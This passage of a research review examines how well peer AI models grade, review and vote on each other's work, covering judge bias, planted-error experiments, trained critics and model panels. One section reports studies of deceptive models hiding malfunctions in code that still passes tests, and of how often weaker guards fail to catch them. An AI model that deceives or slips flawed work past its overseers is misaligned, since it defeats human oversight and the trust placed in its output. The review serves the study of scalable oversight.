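| Trivia with passages | Mistral 7B, 64% | Qwen 7B, 65% | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| Trivia with passages | Qwen 0.5B, 41% | Llama 3 8B, 43% | 0.78 | 0.62 |
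| Trivia without passages | Mistral 7B, 66% | Llama 3 8B, 67% | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Five pairs provide little evidence, and the fourth is doubtful. Llama 3 8B scored 67% on trivia without the passages but only 43% with them, so the lower score may reflect the format of its answers more than its knowledge. A pair just outside the five-point limit also suggests the opposite conclusion. Llama 3 8B was 5.3 points more accurate than OLMo 7B on MMLU, and its perplexity on OLMo's answers had an AUROC of 0.82, while OLMo's own entropy was no better than guessing. A peer's perplexity may be most useful when the policy's own uncertainty is uninformative, which a team can check before paying for a second model.

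On the trivia questions, a stronger peer helped. The correlation between the accuracy gap and the AUROC was 0.63 with passages (p = 0.03), and the same calculation on the published results without passages gives 0.61. Gorbett and Jana suggest that on open-ended questions the peer must know something the policy doesn't, and that a peer of the same size may have the same gaps in knowledge.

Peers of nearly equal ability did much better when they answered the question themselves. On GSM8K, OLMo 7B was 84% accurate and Qwen 7B was 90% accurate. Disagreement between their final answers predicted OLMo's errors with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.74 for Qwen's perplexity and 0.75 for OLMo's own entropy. Some of the weak results in the table may therefore be due to the low-compute scoring method rather than the peer's lack of ability. Gorbett and Jana did not test any peer less accurate than the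 policy.

### Measuring a model with a judge that is no better

Developers also use judges to estimate how accurate a model is overall, and a judge weaker than the model can distort these estimates badly. Suppose a judge answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. Models A and B both get those 80 right, but A also gets 5 of the others right and B gets 10. If the judge's answers serve as the answer key, A scores 95 and B scores 90, so the better model gets the lower score.

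A small set of human labels can correct for a judge's bias. The judge scores a very large number of answers, people label a few hundred of them, and the average difference between the two on the labelled answers is subtracted from the judge's overall average. If the judge passes 85% of all answers, but its pass rate on the labelled ones is 4 points higher than the human pass rate, the corrected estimate is 81%. Although the 85% is precise because it comes from so many answers, the 4-point correction comes from only a few hundred labels, which limits the precision of the corrected estimate.

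Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved how much a judge can help in this procedure. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth. For accept-or-reject verdicts, no unbiased method that treats the judge as a black box can make each human label worth more than

1 / (1 − ρ²)

labels without a judge. They also proved that ρ² is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers are (and at least half the time). The judge can then at best halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it scores. For a judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit is a factor of four with the standard correction method.

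In practice the savings were usually smaller. Dorner and colleagues found that, on MMLU and a chat benchmark, accept-or-reject verdicts saved more than half of the labels only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The limit does not apply when judging is much easier than answering, because a judge that couldn't do the task itself can still judge correctly more often than the model answers correctly.

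The theorem doesn't directly limit how well a peer can catch individual errors. Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 answers right, and a grader rejects all 100 wrong answers along with 100 right ones. The grader is also right 900 times, so it is no more accurate than the policy. By the formula, it makes each human label worth at most 1.8 labels, because only labels can show how many of the 200 rejections are correct. But all the errors are among those 200 answers, so a person can find them without reading the other 800.

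### Learning from a smaller model

A second model can also label examples for training. Burns and colleagues found that a large model trained on a small model's labels can become more accurate than the small model, an effect they called *weak-to-strong generalization*. They argued that the labels draw out knowledge the large model already has. Goel and colleagues later tested whether the large model also gains knowledge that only the small model had.

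In one study, four supervisor models with 1 to 3 billion parameters each learned a task from correct answers, then labelled new examples for three student models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Across 15 language tasks, the students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, while the supervisors averaged 79.2%.

Student models gained more when their mistakes were less similar to the supervisor's, as measured by CAPA. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it weakened to −0.35 when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. Much of the apparent benefit of different knowledge is therefore hard to separate from the effect of the accuracy gap.

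A more direct test compared each student, trained on the supervisor's labels, with a copy trained on the correct answers. When the copy was wrong and the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time. Goel and colleagues attribute this to knowledge that passed from the supervisor to the student, but some of it may be luck, because two training runs of one model seldom get exactly the same questions wrong. When the supervisor was wrong and the copy was right, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so the students often overcame the supervisor's mistakes by using what they already knew.

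The supervisors were "weak" only in being smaller than the students, and on average they were 4.1 points more accurate than the students were before training. Goel and colleagues report in an appendix that less accurate supervisors lowered the students' accuracy, and they left those supervisors out of the analysis. The experiment therefore shows that a small model with specialized training can teach a larger one, but it doesn't support using a supervisor that is worse at the task.

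### When the policy tries to fool the grader

Most of the evidence so far concerns honest mistakes, but a gap in ability could matter more if a policy tries to get bad work past its grader. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studied this with four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent instructed to deceive it. In one, the opponent hides a malfunction in a program that must still pass its tests, and the guard inspects the code.

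They gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as guard and one as opponent. Elo is the rating system used in chess, and the guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − guard's rating)/400))

A guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers. In their model, skill at a game stays flat until a player is able enough to play at all, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability no longer helps.

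The effect of a gap in general ability depends on how much each side improves as its ability rises. In debates, where the guard judges between two opponents arguing opposite sides, more able models were better judges but hardly better at persuading the judge. When the opponent had to hide a malfunction and the guard had to spot it, ability helped opponents more than guards. Stronger opponents produced working malfunctions more often, but these were no harder to spot.

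Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight of an opponent 400 points above the guard in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 10.0% with hidden malfunctions, and 13.5% and 9.4% in their other two games. The debate result is poor, because a judge that picked a side at random would win half of the debates. The 10.0% may be too pessimistic, because it comes from extending the fitted lines, and in the games actually played, even the strongest opponents won little more than half the time against the weakest guards.

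Equal ability doesn't guarantee success either. The fitted lines for hidden malfunctions show a guard with an advantage over an equally able opponent when both are weak, but not when both are strong. A peer that works well today might therefore work less well in a later generation, even if the two models remain evenly matched.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, found that ordinary judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive model was 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Their alternative, *peer prediction*, doesn't ask the weak model which answer is right. The weak model reads one participant's answer and predicts another participant's answer to the same question. The first answer's score is

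log P(other answer, given this one) − log P(other answer)

An answer scores log 3, or about 1.1, if reading it raises the probability of the other answer from 0.2 to 0.6. It scores about −0.7 if reading it lowers that probability from 0.2 to 0.1. These scores still separated honest from deceptive answers when the participants were more than 100 times the size of the weak model.

Peer prediction can work with a less capable grader, but it needs other answers that don't contain the same error. The guarantees that Qiu and colleagues prove don't cover collusion. Two honest models that share a misconception would probably also raise each other's scores, because each one's wrong answer helps predict the other's. The test of very large capability gaps distinguished models told to be honest from models told to deceive, so its results may not apply to honest mistakes.

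### What counts as a match

"Matched capability" usually means that two models have similar overall scores, but it could also mean that the peer is skilled enough to catch the errors made by the model it grades. A peer can meet one definition without meeting the other.

In the study by Zhou and colleagues, models that solved more problems were generally better graders, with a correlation above 0.9 on problems of medium difficulty. The link was weaker on hard problems. In mathematics, the graders' average accuracy on right and wrong answers levelled off at about 65%, and in other subjects greater ability hardly helped. GPT-4o had little advantage over Qwen2.5-7B when grading strong models' answers, because neither caught many of the errors in them.

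Graders in that experiment often worked out their own solution and compared it with the policy's. When they rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, their own solution contained a mistake 39.1% of the time. A grader's problem-solving ability therefore affects how many correct answers it rejects as well as how many errors it catches.

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact condition for a related choice, whether to replace some of a policy's attempts with a second model's. Doing so raises the chance of at least one correct attempt only if the second model does better than the policy on the problems the policy still fails. The second model's overall score doesn't matter, so a weaker model can qualify.

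The same reasoning applies when the peer answers each question and a program compares the answers. Suppose the policy solves 800 of 1,000 problems, and a weaker model solves only 600, including 100 of the policy's 200 failures. Comparing answers exposes at least those 100 errors. A peer as accurate as the policy, with an error correlation of 0.4, would solve 96 of the policy's failures, so the weaker model is just as good at exposing errors. But the weaker model also raises 300 false alarms, compared with 96 for the more accurate peer. That may be acceptable if people check the flagged answers, but it would be very wasteful if the system discards them.

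A model can even be better at a task than a generally stronger one. In a small experiment reported in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5 write programs over twelve rounds, each building on the programs that had scored best on a mix of visible tests and a judge's rating. One task was to merge overlapping or touching intervals. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge, 90 of 96 programs in one run and 93 of 96 in another got high scores but failed hidden tests. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, 4 of 96 did.

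The faulty programs merged the intervals 1 to 2 and 3 to 4, which don't touch. Opus noticed the line responsible and cited it as a reason for full marks. When Gozel asked the judges to write the program themselves, Opus succeeded once in three attempts and Haiku all three times. This is a single task with one run for the smaller judge, but it shows that a model's general rank can be a poor guide to its ability on a particular task. All three models were Claude models, so a different developer's training can't explain why Haiku did better.

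Graders with similar overall scores can also make different errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 had similar scores as graders but shared only 16.1% of their errors on research tasks and 20.6% on coding tasks. These figures don't show that the models' errors were independent, because two graders that each independently got a fifth of the items wrong would both be wrong on about 11% of the items that at least one got wrong.

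A team can test a candidate grader's skill. Gozel's probe took only twelve calls per judge, and it also showed that neither judge could solve a second task, on which a judge's own wrong solution made a poor answer key. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a more direct check, measuring how often the grader accepts the policy's actual errors. The team would have to repeat this check as the policy improves, since a grader that caught an older model's errors may miss those of its successor. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed checks more often, but resetting the pass mark removed this effect for graders that give scores.

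## Reviews of code and documents with planted errors

Nobody can tell what share of the errors in a long tutorial a reviewer caught without knowing how many there were, so experimenters plant errors and count how many each reviewer reports. Reviewing in these tests is harder than marking an answer right or wrong, because the reviewer has to find and describe each error.

### Ten kinds of review

Song used 30 pieces of work that Claude Opus 4.6 had written in Korean: ten code modules, ten technical tutorials and ten scripts for talks. Each contained five planted errors of different types, such as a false fact, an internal contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150. Claude reviewed the work once and then a second time in the session that produced it, and also in new sessions. Three peers also reviewed it: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter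 and cheaper model. Reviewers in new sessions saw either the finished work alone or the work with the original request. This made ten conditions, and Song ran each one three times on every piece, for 900 sessions.

A reviewer can catch more errors simply by listing more suspicions, so Song measured two things. *Recall* is the share of the planted errors that a review finds, and *precision* is the share of its findings that match a planted error. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

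F1 = 2 × matched findings / (all findings + planted errors)

Suppose a piece contains five errors. A review that lists five findings and catches two of the errors has an F1 of 4/10, or 40%. A review that lists 15 findings and catches four has an F1 of 8/20, also 40%. A team that worries most about missed errors would prefer the longer list, so F1 alone isn't enough to choose a reviewer.

| Reviewer | What it saw | F1 | Recall | Precision |
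|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Work and request | 32.3% | 38.4% | 28.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | Work only | 32.1% | 39.8% | 27.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work only | 29.0% | 29.3% | 29.2% |
| Claude, new session | Work only | 28.6% | 27.1% | 31.5% |
| Claude, original session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 28.3% | 26.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work only | 27.0% | 23.9% | 34.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Work and request | 26.8% | 24.9% | 30.6% |
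| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Work and request | 24.0% | 20.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude, new session | Work and request | 23.8% | 21.8% | 27.4% |
| Claude, original session, second review | Whole conversation and first review | 21.7% | 22.7% | 21.0% |

GPT-5.4 had the highest F1, but its lead over a fresh session of Claude that saw only the work was not statistically significant. Song notes that this doesn't prove the two are equally good. Only Claude's second review in the original session differed significantly from the fresh session. A single review in the original session scored within 1.5 points of the fresh session, a smaller gap than the bias Khullar and colleagues measured might suggest. Khullar's models rated their own work, whereas Song asked for a list of faults, which may leave less room for leniency.

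Gemini 2.5 Flash did no better than a fresh session of Claude, although it comes from another developer. Its findings were the most precise in the experiment, but it reported so few that it caught less than a quarter of the errors. Song takes the differences among the peer models as a sign that capability may matter more than independence. That evidence is weak, because whether the gap between GPT and Flash is statistically significant depends on how Song scores sessions that crashed or returned unusable output.

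### One review by each model, or two by the same one

In the first run, Claude's fresh-session reviews found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT's found 64. Both found 35 of the same errors, so together they found 85. Two fresh-session reviews by Claude together found only 64. The difference is 14 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22.0, so it is probably not due to chance in which 30 pieces Song chose. All four reviews used the same prompt and saw only the work.

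A team with a budget for two reviews could also get both from GPT. On the 29 pieces where no session failed, two GPT reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82. The interval for this difference runs from −2.1 to 10.3 points. The mixed pair found more errors than either same-model pair, as expected if GPT and Claude have different blind spots. If GPT were a better reviewer with the same blind spots, the mixed pair should have scored between the other two. But the interval also allows a small advantage for the GPT pair, so Song's results don't show how much of the 14 points came from GPT being different and how much from it being better at finding errors.

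Results also varied a lot from run to run. Claude's three fresh-session runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors. The headline comparison uses the best of these in both the mixed pair and the Claude-only pair, so the other Claude run had far fewer catches to contribute than GPT did. Even so, 29 of GPT's 64 catches (45%) were new, compared with at most 28% of the other Claude run's. A run that finds few errors probably finds the easy ones, which may explain some of that gap. The comparison across every combination of runs is more reassuring, because the worst mixed pair found 67 errors and the best Claude-only pair found 64.

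Claude and GPT still missed many of the same errors. One found 56 and the other 64, and together they found 85. If the errors each found had been independent of the other's, they would have found about 96 together. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised the total only to 87.

Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, meaning the percentage of errors caught by at least one review that were caught by both. The overlap averaged 52% between two new Claude sessions and was 60% between Claude's original session and a new one, so starting a new session hardly changed which errors Claude caught. Changing the model made more difference. Claude's overlap was 46% with GPT and 37% with Flash, though Flash's figure is low partly because it caught fewer errors.

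### Code, tutorials and false alarms

The best reviewer depended on the kind of work. The table shows F1 for each kind.

| Work | Claude, new session, work only | GPT-5.4, work only | GPT-5.4, work and request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 40.7% | 29.8% | 37.2% |
| Tutorials | 24.5% | 40.7% | 42.1% |
| Scripts for talks | 20.7% | 25.8% | 15.4% |

On code, GPT with the request caught slightly more errors than Claude (40.0% against 36.7%), but more of its findings matched no planted error. On tutorials, every peer condition beat every Claude condition, even with Flash, the weakest peer. Song suggests that Claude understands the structure of its own code better, and that a different model brings different expectations to a document. Both explanations are guesses, and each row is based on only ten pieces. Showing GPT the request raised its score on code by 7.4 points and lowered it on scripts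 by 10.4, so what a team shows its reviewer may matter as much as which reviewer it picks.

The peers produced 1,995 findings that matched no planted error. A keyword search attributed 187 of them (9.4%) to gaps or biases in the peer's own training. In 136 of those, the peer flagged features or tools specific to Claude as non-existent. According to *Cross-Context Review*, Song's earlier study of the same material, the pieces covered topics such as CLAUDE.md, the instruction file that Anthropic's coding assistant reads. A model from another developer may never have seen such a file in training. These false alarms come from the same kind of difference in knowledge that let Gemini catch the swapped fuel reserves, except that here the peer, not Claude, lacked the relevant information.

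Severity labels did little to separate false alarms from catches. The peers marked 54.7% of their unmatched findings as major or critical, compared with 28.2% of Claude's. Some unmatched findings may be right, because Song counted genuine faults as false alarms if they hadn't been planted.

### How far to trust the counts

Claude both wrote the work and planted the errors. To plant a false fact, a model generally has to know the true one and change it. The planted errors therefore mostly test whether a reviewer notices a fault, and they are unlikely to include a false belief like the one about fuel reserves. A peer might help more with Claude's real mistakes than it did here, or less if those mistakes come from problems that are hard for every model.

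A program scored each finding to determine whether it counted as a catch, and nobody checked the results by hand. A finding earned three points for naming the right line, up to four for keywords in common with the description of the error, and one for the right error type. It needed only two points, so a finding that named the right line but described a different problem could count as a catch. The program may also have missed some of Claude's catches, because 20 of the 30 fresh-session reviews in the first run were in English and the error descriptions were in Korean. But language probably doesn't explain Claude's poor results on tutorials, because the reviews in its other three conditions were mostly in Korean, at least in that run, and did no better.

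The records of Claude's reviews are the weakest part of the data. They come from the earlier study, which kept summaries of the findings but no raw output. Song excluded one of the original-session runs because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the result files. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single review in the original session would have been significant in the earlier study's tests. GPT may have had access to the answer key, because it worked through a coding agent that could read files in its working directory, and Song has no record of which directory that was. However, none of GPT's findings mentions the answer key.

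Song also tried the pairing on errors that nobody had planted, using published verdicts on 900 responses by two older models, GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B. Each model had judged its own responses, and Claude 3 Opus served as the peer. One self-judgement plus one peer judgement caught about as many wrong responses as two self-judgements with different prompts (a difference of 0.5 points, with an interval from −1.2 to 2.2). This doesn't support the main result, but it doesn't contradict it either, because these were yes-or-no verdicts by models from early 2024.

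Planted-error experiments are often so small that chance can produce an apparent effect. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, had OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini review eight files three times each. A single pass found the planted defect in 14 of 24 attempts. In other runs, both models revised their lists of findings after the first pass, and they found the defect 18 times when each saw the other's list and 22 times when neither did.

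The increase from 14 to 22 catches in 24 attempts looks significant (p = 0.017) if the attempts are independent. But the three attempts on each file tend to succeed or fail together, and treating each file as one observation raises the p-value to 0.0625. Kwon also found that the first passes caught the defect 14, 15 and 20 times, even though their prompts were identical. Revising made less difference than this, adding at most three catches, all in one file. Kwon detected no benefit from showing a reviewer the other model's findings. Song's main tests avoid the error of counting related attempts as independent, because they treat each piece of work as one observation.

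### Checking instructions for a laboratory robot

Choi, Kim and colleagues found in *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation* (2026) that a peer's skill at checking can matter more than its model family. They had seven GPT and Llama models translate 30 laboratory protocols for ELISA, a common test that measures proteins and other substances in a sample. The models translated the protocols into a structured form, which a rule-based program turned into commands for a robot. A checking model compared the result with the original protocol and described any error to the translator, which had up to three attempts. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Llama 4 Maverick each served as the checker for every translator. Human experts had prepared the correct answers.

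With Claude as the checker, the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick rose from about 0.4 to between 0.7 and 0.8. No translator improved noticeably with GPT-5 or Llama as the checker, even when the checker and translator came from different families. GPT-5's failure as a checker is surprising because it was the best of the seven translators, with an accuracy of 0.998 before any correction. Evidently, a model can be excellent at a task and still not usefully help another model do it.

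Choi and colleagues say GPT-5 and Llama passed work too easily, but that can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5 passed only about 5% to 60% of the first attempts by weaker translators such as GPT-4.1-mini. Almost none of the rejected attempts passed later, so GPT-5's feedback may have been too vague or too inaccurate to act on. A team that only wanted to block bad commands might have found GPT-5 more useful than these results suggest.

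Choi and colleagues also conclude that correction works when the feedback comes from an outside model, but their results support a narrower claim. Feedback from GPT-5 didn't help the Llama translators, even though GPT-5 was an outside model. Claude never worked as a translator, so the study doesn't show whether it would have checked its own translations just as well.

### A critic trained to find bugs

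If checking is a separate skill, a developer can train its own model to do it and may not need another company's. OpenAI tried this with CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of code. CriticGPT started from the same checkpoint as ChatGPT, so the two had identical pretraining (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, 2024).

Most of the critic's training data came from planted bugs. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into answers that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. They tested the bugs on an existing critic and aimed for ones that it missed at least once in three tries. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code. These rankings were used to train a reward model to predict human preferences, and the critic was trained against that model with reinforcement learning.

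CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each example. ChatGPT, when prompted for a critique, also beat the reviewers, but by less. Both models came from the same base, so the difference between them came from training. McAleese and colleagues estimate very roughly that ChatGPT would have needed 30 times as much pretraining compute to match CriticGPT on these bugs, even when CriticGPT did not use the search step that normally chose its best critique from several candidates.

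The results on planted bugs probably overstate CriticGPT's ability, because most of its training used bugs of the same kind. Contractors preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on planted bugs, but 63% of the time on errors ChatGPT had made. CriticGPT also invented bugs more often than people did. People who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

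In another test, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training data that a person had rated flawless. Where it reported a problem, a human reviewer who saw the critique found a serious fault in 24% of cases. Without critiques, a second person gave answers rated flawless a similarly low rating only 6% of the time. Part of the gap may come from reviewers trusting the critique too readily. But CriticGPT, which shared ChatGPT's pretraining, seems to have found many faults that people had missed, most of them outside programming. McAleese and colleagues did not compare it with a critic from another developer, which might have done better with the same training.

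### Peer review in commercial tools

Companies already sell review by a second model, and some have published measurements. Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork Now Available in the Frontier Program* (2026) describes a feature called Critique, in which Claude reviews research reports that GPT drafts. In *Introducing multi-model intelligence in Researcher* (2026), gauravanand reports results on DRACO, a benchmark of 100 complex research tasks. Microsoft's system with Critique improved the overall score by 7.0 points, with a standard error of 1.9, and beat Perplexity's Deep Research by 13.88%. The scores for competing products come from an earlier paper. A lead over another company's product could come from any part of Microsoft's system, so it doesn't measure how much the reviewer added.

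GitHub made a closer comparison when it tested Rubber Duck on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of large, difficult problems from open-source projects. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with GPT-5.4 as its reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and Claude Opus 4.6, a stronger model. On problems that involve at least three files and normally take 70 or more steps, the reviewer raised Sonnet's score by 3.8%. GitHub gives no result for Sonnet reviewed by a second Sonnet session, so some or all of the gain could have come from having any review.

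In May, GitHub said that the same benefits now applied to GPT's work with Claude as the reviewer. But a pairing may not work equally well in both directions. In the experiment by Xiang and colleagues, Claude's reviews improved GPT's programs, but GPT's reviews made Claude's programs worse. The experiment also compared Claude's reviews of GPT-5.5's programs with reviews by a fresh session of GPT-5.5, a comparison that GitHub left out. Review by the fresh session cost about $0.95 for each passing program it added to GPT-5.5's total, and review by Claude cost about $1.40. Claude's reviews added six more passing programs than the fresh session's did, at about $2.50 for each extra one.

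## Experiments with panels of several models

A third or fourth model might catch errors that the first two miss, although a third reviewer hardly helped in Song's planted-error experiment. Song pooled the reviewers' findings, whereas most panels vote. Voting has support from a theorem by the Marquis de Condorcet, who showed in 1785 that if voters judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right more than half the time, the majority's accuracy approaches certainty as the number of voters grows.

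Two papers seem to disagree about how well panels of AI models work. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models together judged about as well as the best of them alone. *LLMs as a Jury* reports that a few models from different developers pick out correct answers much better than one model can from its own repeated attempts.

### Nine judges and two effective votes

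Kohli had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 items from a language-inference test. Each item has two sentences, and the model says whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The dog is asleep" contradicts "The dog is running". One hundred people had labelled each item, and their most common label counted as correct.

The judges often failed on the same items, with an average error correlation of 0.391 between pairs. To show what this costs, Kohli calculates an *effective number of votes*. Score each judge 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. If every judge's score has variance *v* and every pair has correlation *r*, the average score of *k* judges has variance *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k*. The average of *n* independent judges would have variance *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

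effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

Nine judges provide 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, effective votes. Five of the judges provide 1.96 on average. The number can't exceed 1/*r*, about 2.6 here, however many judges a team adds.

On average, a single judge was right on 67.5% of the items. If nine such judges made errors independently, at least five would be right on about 87% of items. The correct label would win even more often, because the wrong votes would split between two labels. Kohli's simulation of independent judges, which also accounts for each judge's typical confusions, predicts a panel accuracy of about 94%. The real panel scored 72.0%, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%. On three other tests, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points.

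All nine judges agreed on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. If the judges had made their errors independently, they would almost never have all agreed on a wrong label. A team that accepted unanimous verdicts without review would have missed 29 errors.

Kohli also tried other ways to count the votes. A standard method that estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of votes alone lowered the panel's accuracy to 70.7%. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy, which requires correct labels, raised it to 72.2%. Weights designed to offset correlated errors reached 72.4% but lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on another test. When most of the judges make the same mistake, any method has few correct votes to give more weight.

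Choosing judges from different families didn't remove the correlation between them. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, with Claude and Gemini the highest at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the panel's effective number of votes to 1.93. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

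### Hard items and contested labels

The predicted 94% is a demanding standard because, as Eckhardt and Lee showed, even independently written programs fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Kohli's simulation accounts for difficulty only by sorting items into three levels according to how much people disagreed about them, and an item that is easy for people may still be hard for every model. Using ten levels raised the share of the 22-point gap that difficulty explains from 6.8% to 13.5%. A finer measure of difficulty for models would probably explain more.

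Some of the judges' "errors" are also debatable. Kohli drew a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most, and 36 of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong came from that third. On 22 of the 51, no label had the support of half the annotators.

But contested labels can't be the whole explanation. On the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel still provided only 2.67 effective votes. On RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is fixed in advance, the panel provided 1.99.

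### Twenty-one judges of product descriptions

*SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) measured a similar dependence in a commercial task. Judges decided whether a product description supports, contradicts or leaves open a stated attribute, such as a colour. The 21 judges were seven models from different families, each run with three prompts.

The error correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The overall average was 0.36, which made the 21 judges equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. The judges within a family were the same model with different prompts, so comparing the two correlations is close to comparing fresh reviews by one model with reviews by its peers. Three prompts to one model gave 89.9% accuracy on average, and one prompt to each of three models gave 91.8%.

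The full panel scored 95.2% and the best single judge 92.1%, whereas Kohli's panel never clearly beat its best member. But the labels favour the full panel, so its true lead is probably smaller than three points. An expert checked an item only if the panel's majority disagreed with the label that came with the data. Scarinci and colleagues accepted the other 88.9% of labels because the panel agreed with them, so on those items the panel is always scored as right and any judge that disagrees with it as wrong. Their audit of 400 accepted labels implies that about 2.4% of all accepted labels are mistaken. Correcting these would lower the panel's score by about two points, and the best judge's by less if that judge had been right on some of them.

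### Why a vote seldom beats the best member

Kim (2026), in *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, tested every possible trio from pools of 20 to 30 models. A majority vote beat the trio's strongest member in 9.95% of trios on MMLU-Pro, 4.68% on a test of common misconceptions, and 0.61% on questions that require combining several documents. Yet in every trio, another member correctly answered some question that the strongest one got wrong. A vote corrects the strongest member's error only if both other members are right, and it overrules the strongest member's right answer if both are wrong. The vote was 2.7 to 3.9 times as likely to overrule a right answer as to correct an error.

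These figures are for a team that knows which model is strongest. When Kim used half of the questions to pick the strongest member and compared that member with the vote on the other half, the vote still won in only 16%, 13% and 3% of trios.

The effective number of votes can't predict these results, because it depends only on pairs of models. Let *D* be the average share of questions on which two members of a trio both fail, and *F* the share on which all three fail. Then

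accuracy of the vote = 1 − 3*D* + 2*F*

In the running example, each model is 80% accurate and the error correlation is 0.4, so *D* is 10.4%. *F* could be anywhere from 0.8% to 10.4%, so the vote's accuracy could be anywhere from 70.4% to 89.6%. Voting could therefore raise or lower accuracy by almost ten percentage points compared with a single model, even though the trio has 1.67 effective votes in every case.

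Chen proves more generally that correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often every model in a pool fails on the same question. That rate limits the accuracy of any method that returns one of the models' own answers. On one set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models in Chen's largest pool failed on the same 17, so even a perfect selector would score only 94.8%. On an easier mix of questions, the best of 15 models scored 92.3%, and a perfect selector would have scored 96.7%. Chen tried four programs that choose which model to ask, and they recovered little or none of that 4.4-point difference.

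Two studies searched through possible panels after seeing the results, and even the best panels they found scored only slightly higher than the best single model. In *From Small to Large* (2026), which used medical questions, the best panel of four scored 89.4%. The best single model scored 88.3% at about a third of the panel's cost, and a vote of all twelve models scored 88.0%. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering test, the best panel of five answered about nine more of the 359 questions correctly than the best single model. One of the five models had only 0.8 billion parameters, so a weak member can sometimes contribute useful votes.

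The choice of members matters somewhat. Tieman and Markou used their file-compression measure to pick panels of five models that write differently from one another. Under majority vote, these panels gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers than other panels of similar ability.

### Panels that solve the problem themselves

In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu uses a panel whose members never see the work they are checking. Qwen3-235B writes twelve attempts at a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solve the problem once, and a program picks the attempt whose answer matches those of the most panel members.

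Liu compared this with two methods that need only Qwen. Self-consistency picks the most common answer among the twelve attempts. In self-scoring, Qwen rates each attempt from 0 to 10, and the attempt with the highest rating is selected. The tests included two years of AIME (an American mathematics competition with 30 problems a year), 674 problems from OlympiadBench, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA. The last row of the table shows how often at least one of the twelve attempts was correct.

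| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-scoring | 30.0% | 33.3% | 62.2% | 26.3% |
| Self-consistency | 36.7% | 33.3% | 65.4% | 33.3% |
| Panel | 56.7% | 40.0% | 72.6% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection | 56.7% | 43.3% | 79.1% | 53.0% |

On AIME 2024, the panel found a correct attempt whenever there was one. Its 20-point lead over self-consistency is only six problems, so its 7.2-point lead on OlympiadBench is better evidence. Its lead on GPQA was not statistically significant. When DeepSeek rather than Qwen wrote the attempts, the panel's lead on OlympiadBench was 4.8 points.

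Self-scoring did no better than counting answers on any of these tests. This doesn't show that solving a problem is a better check than judging a solution, because the scorer had also written the attempts and Liu didn't ask an ordinary peer model to score them. Four models trained to grade solutions did no better than the panel on the four tests where Liu compared them.

### The shared-error floor

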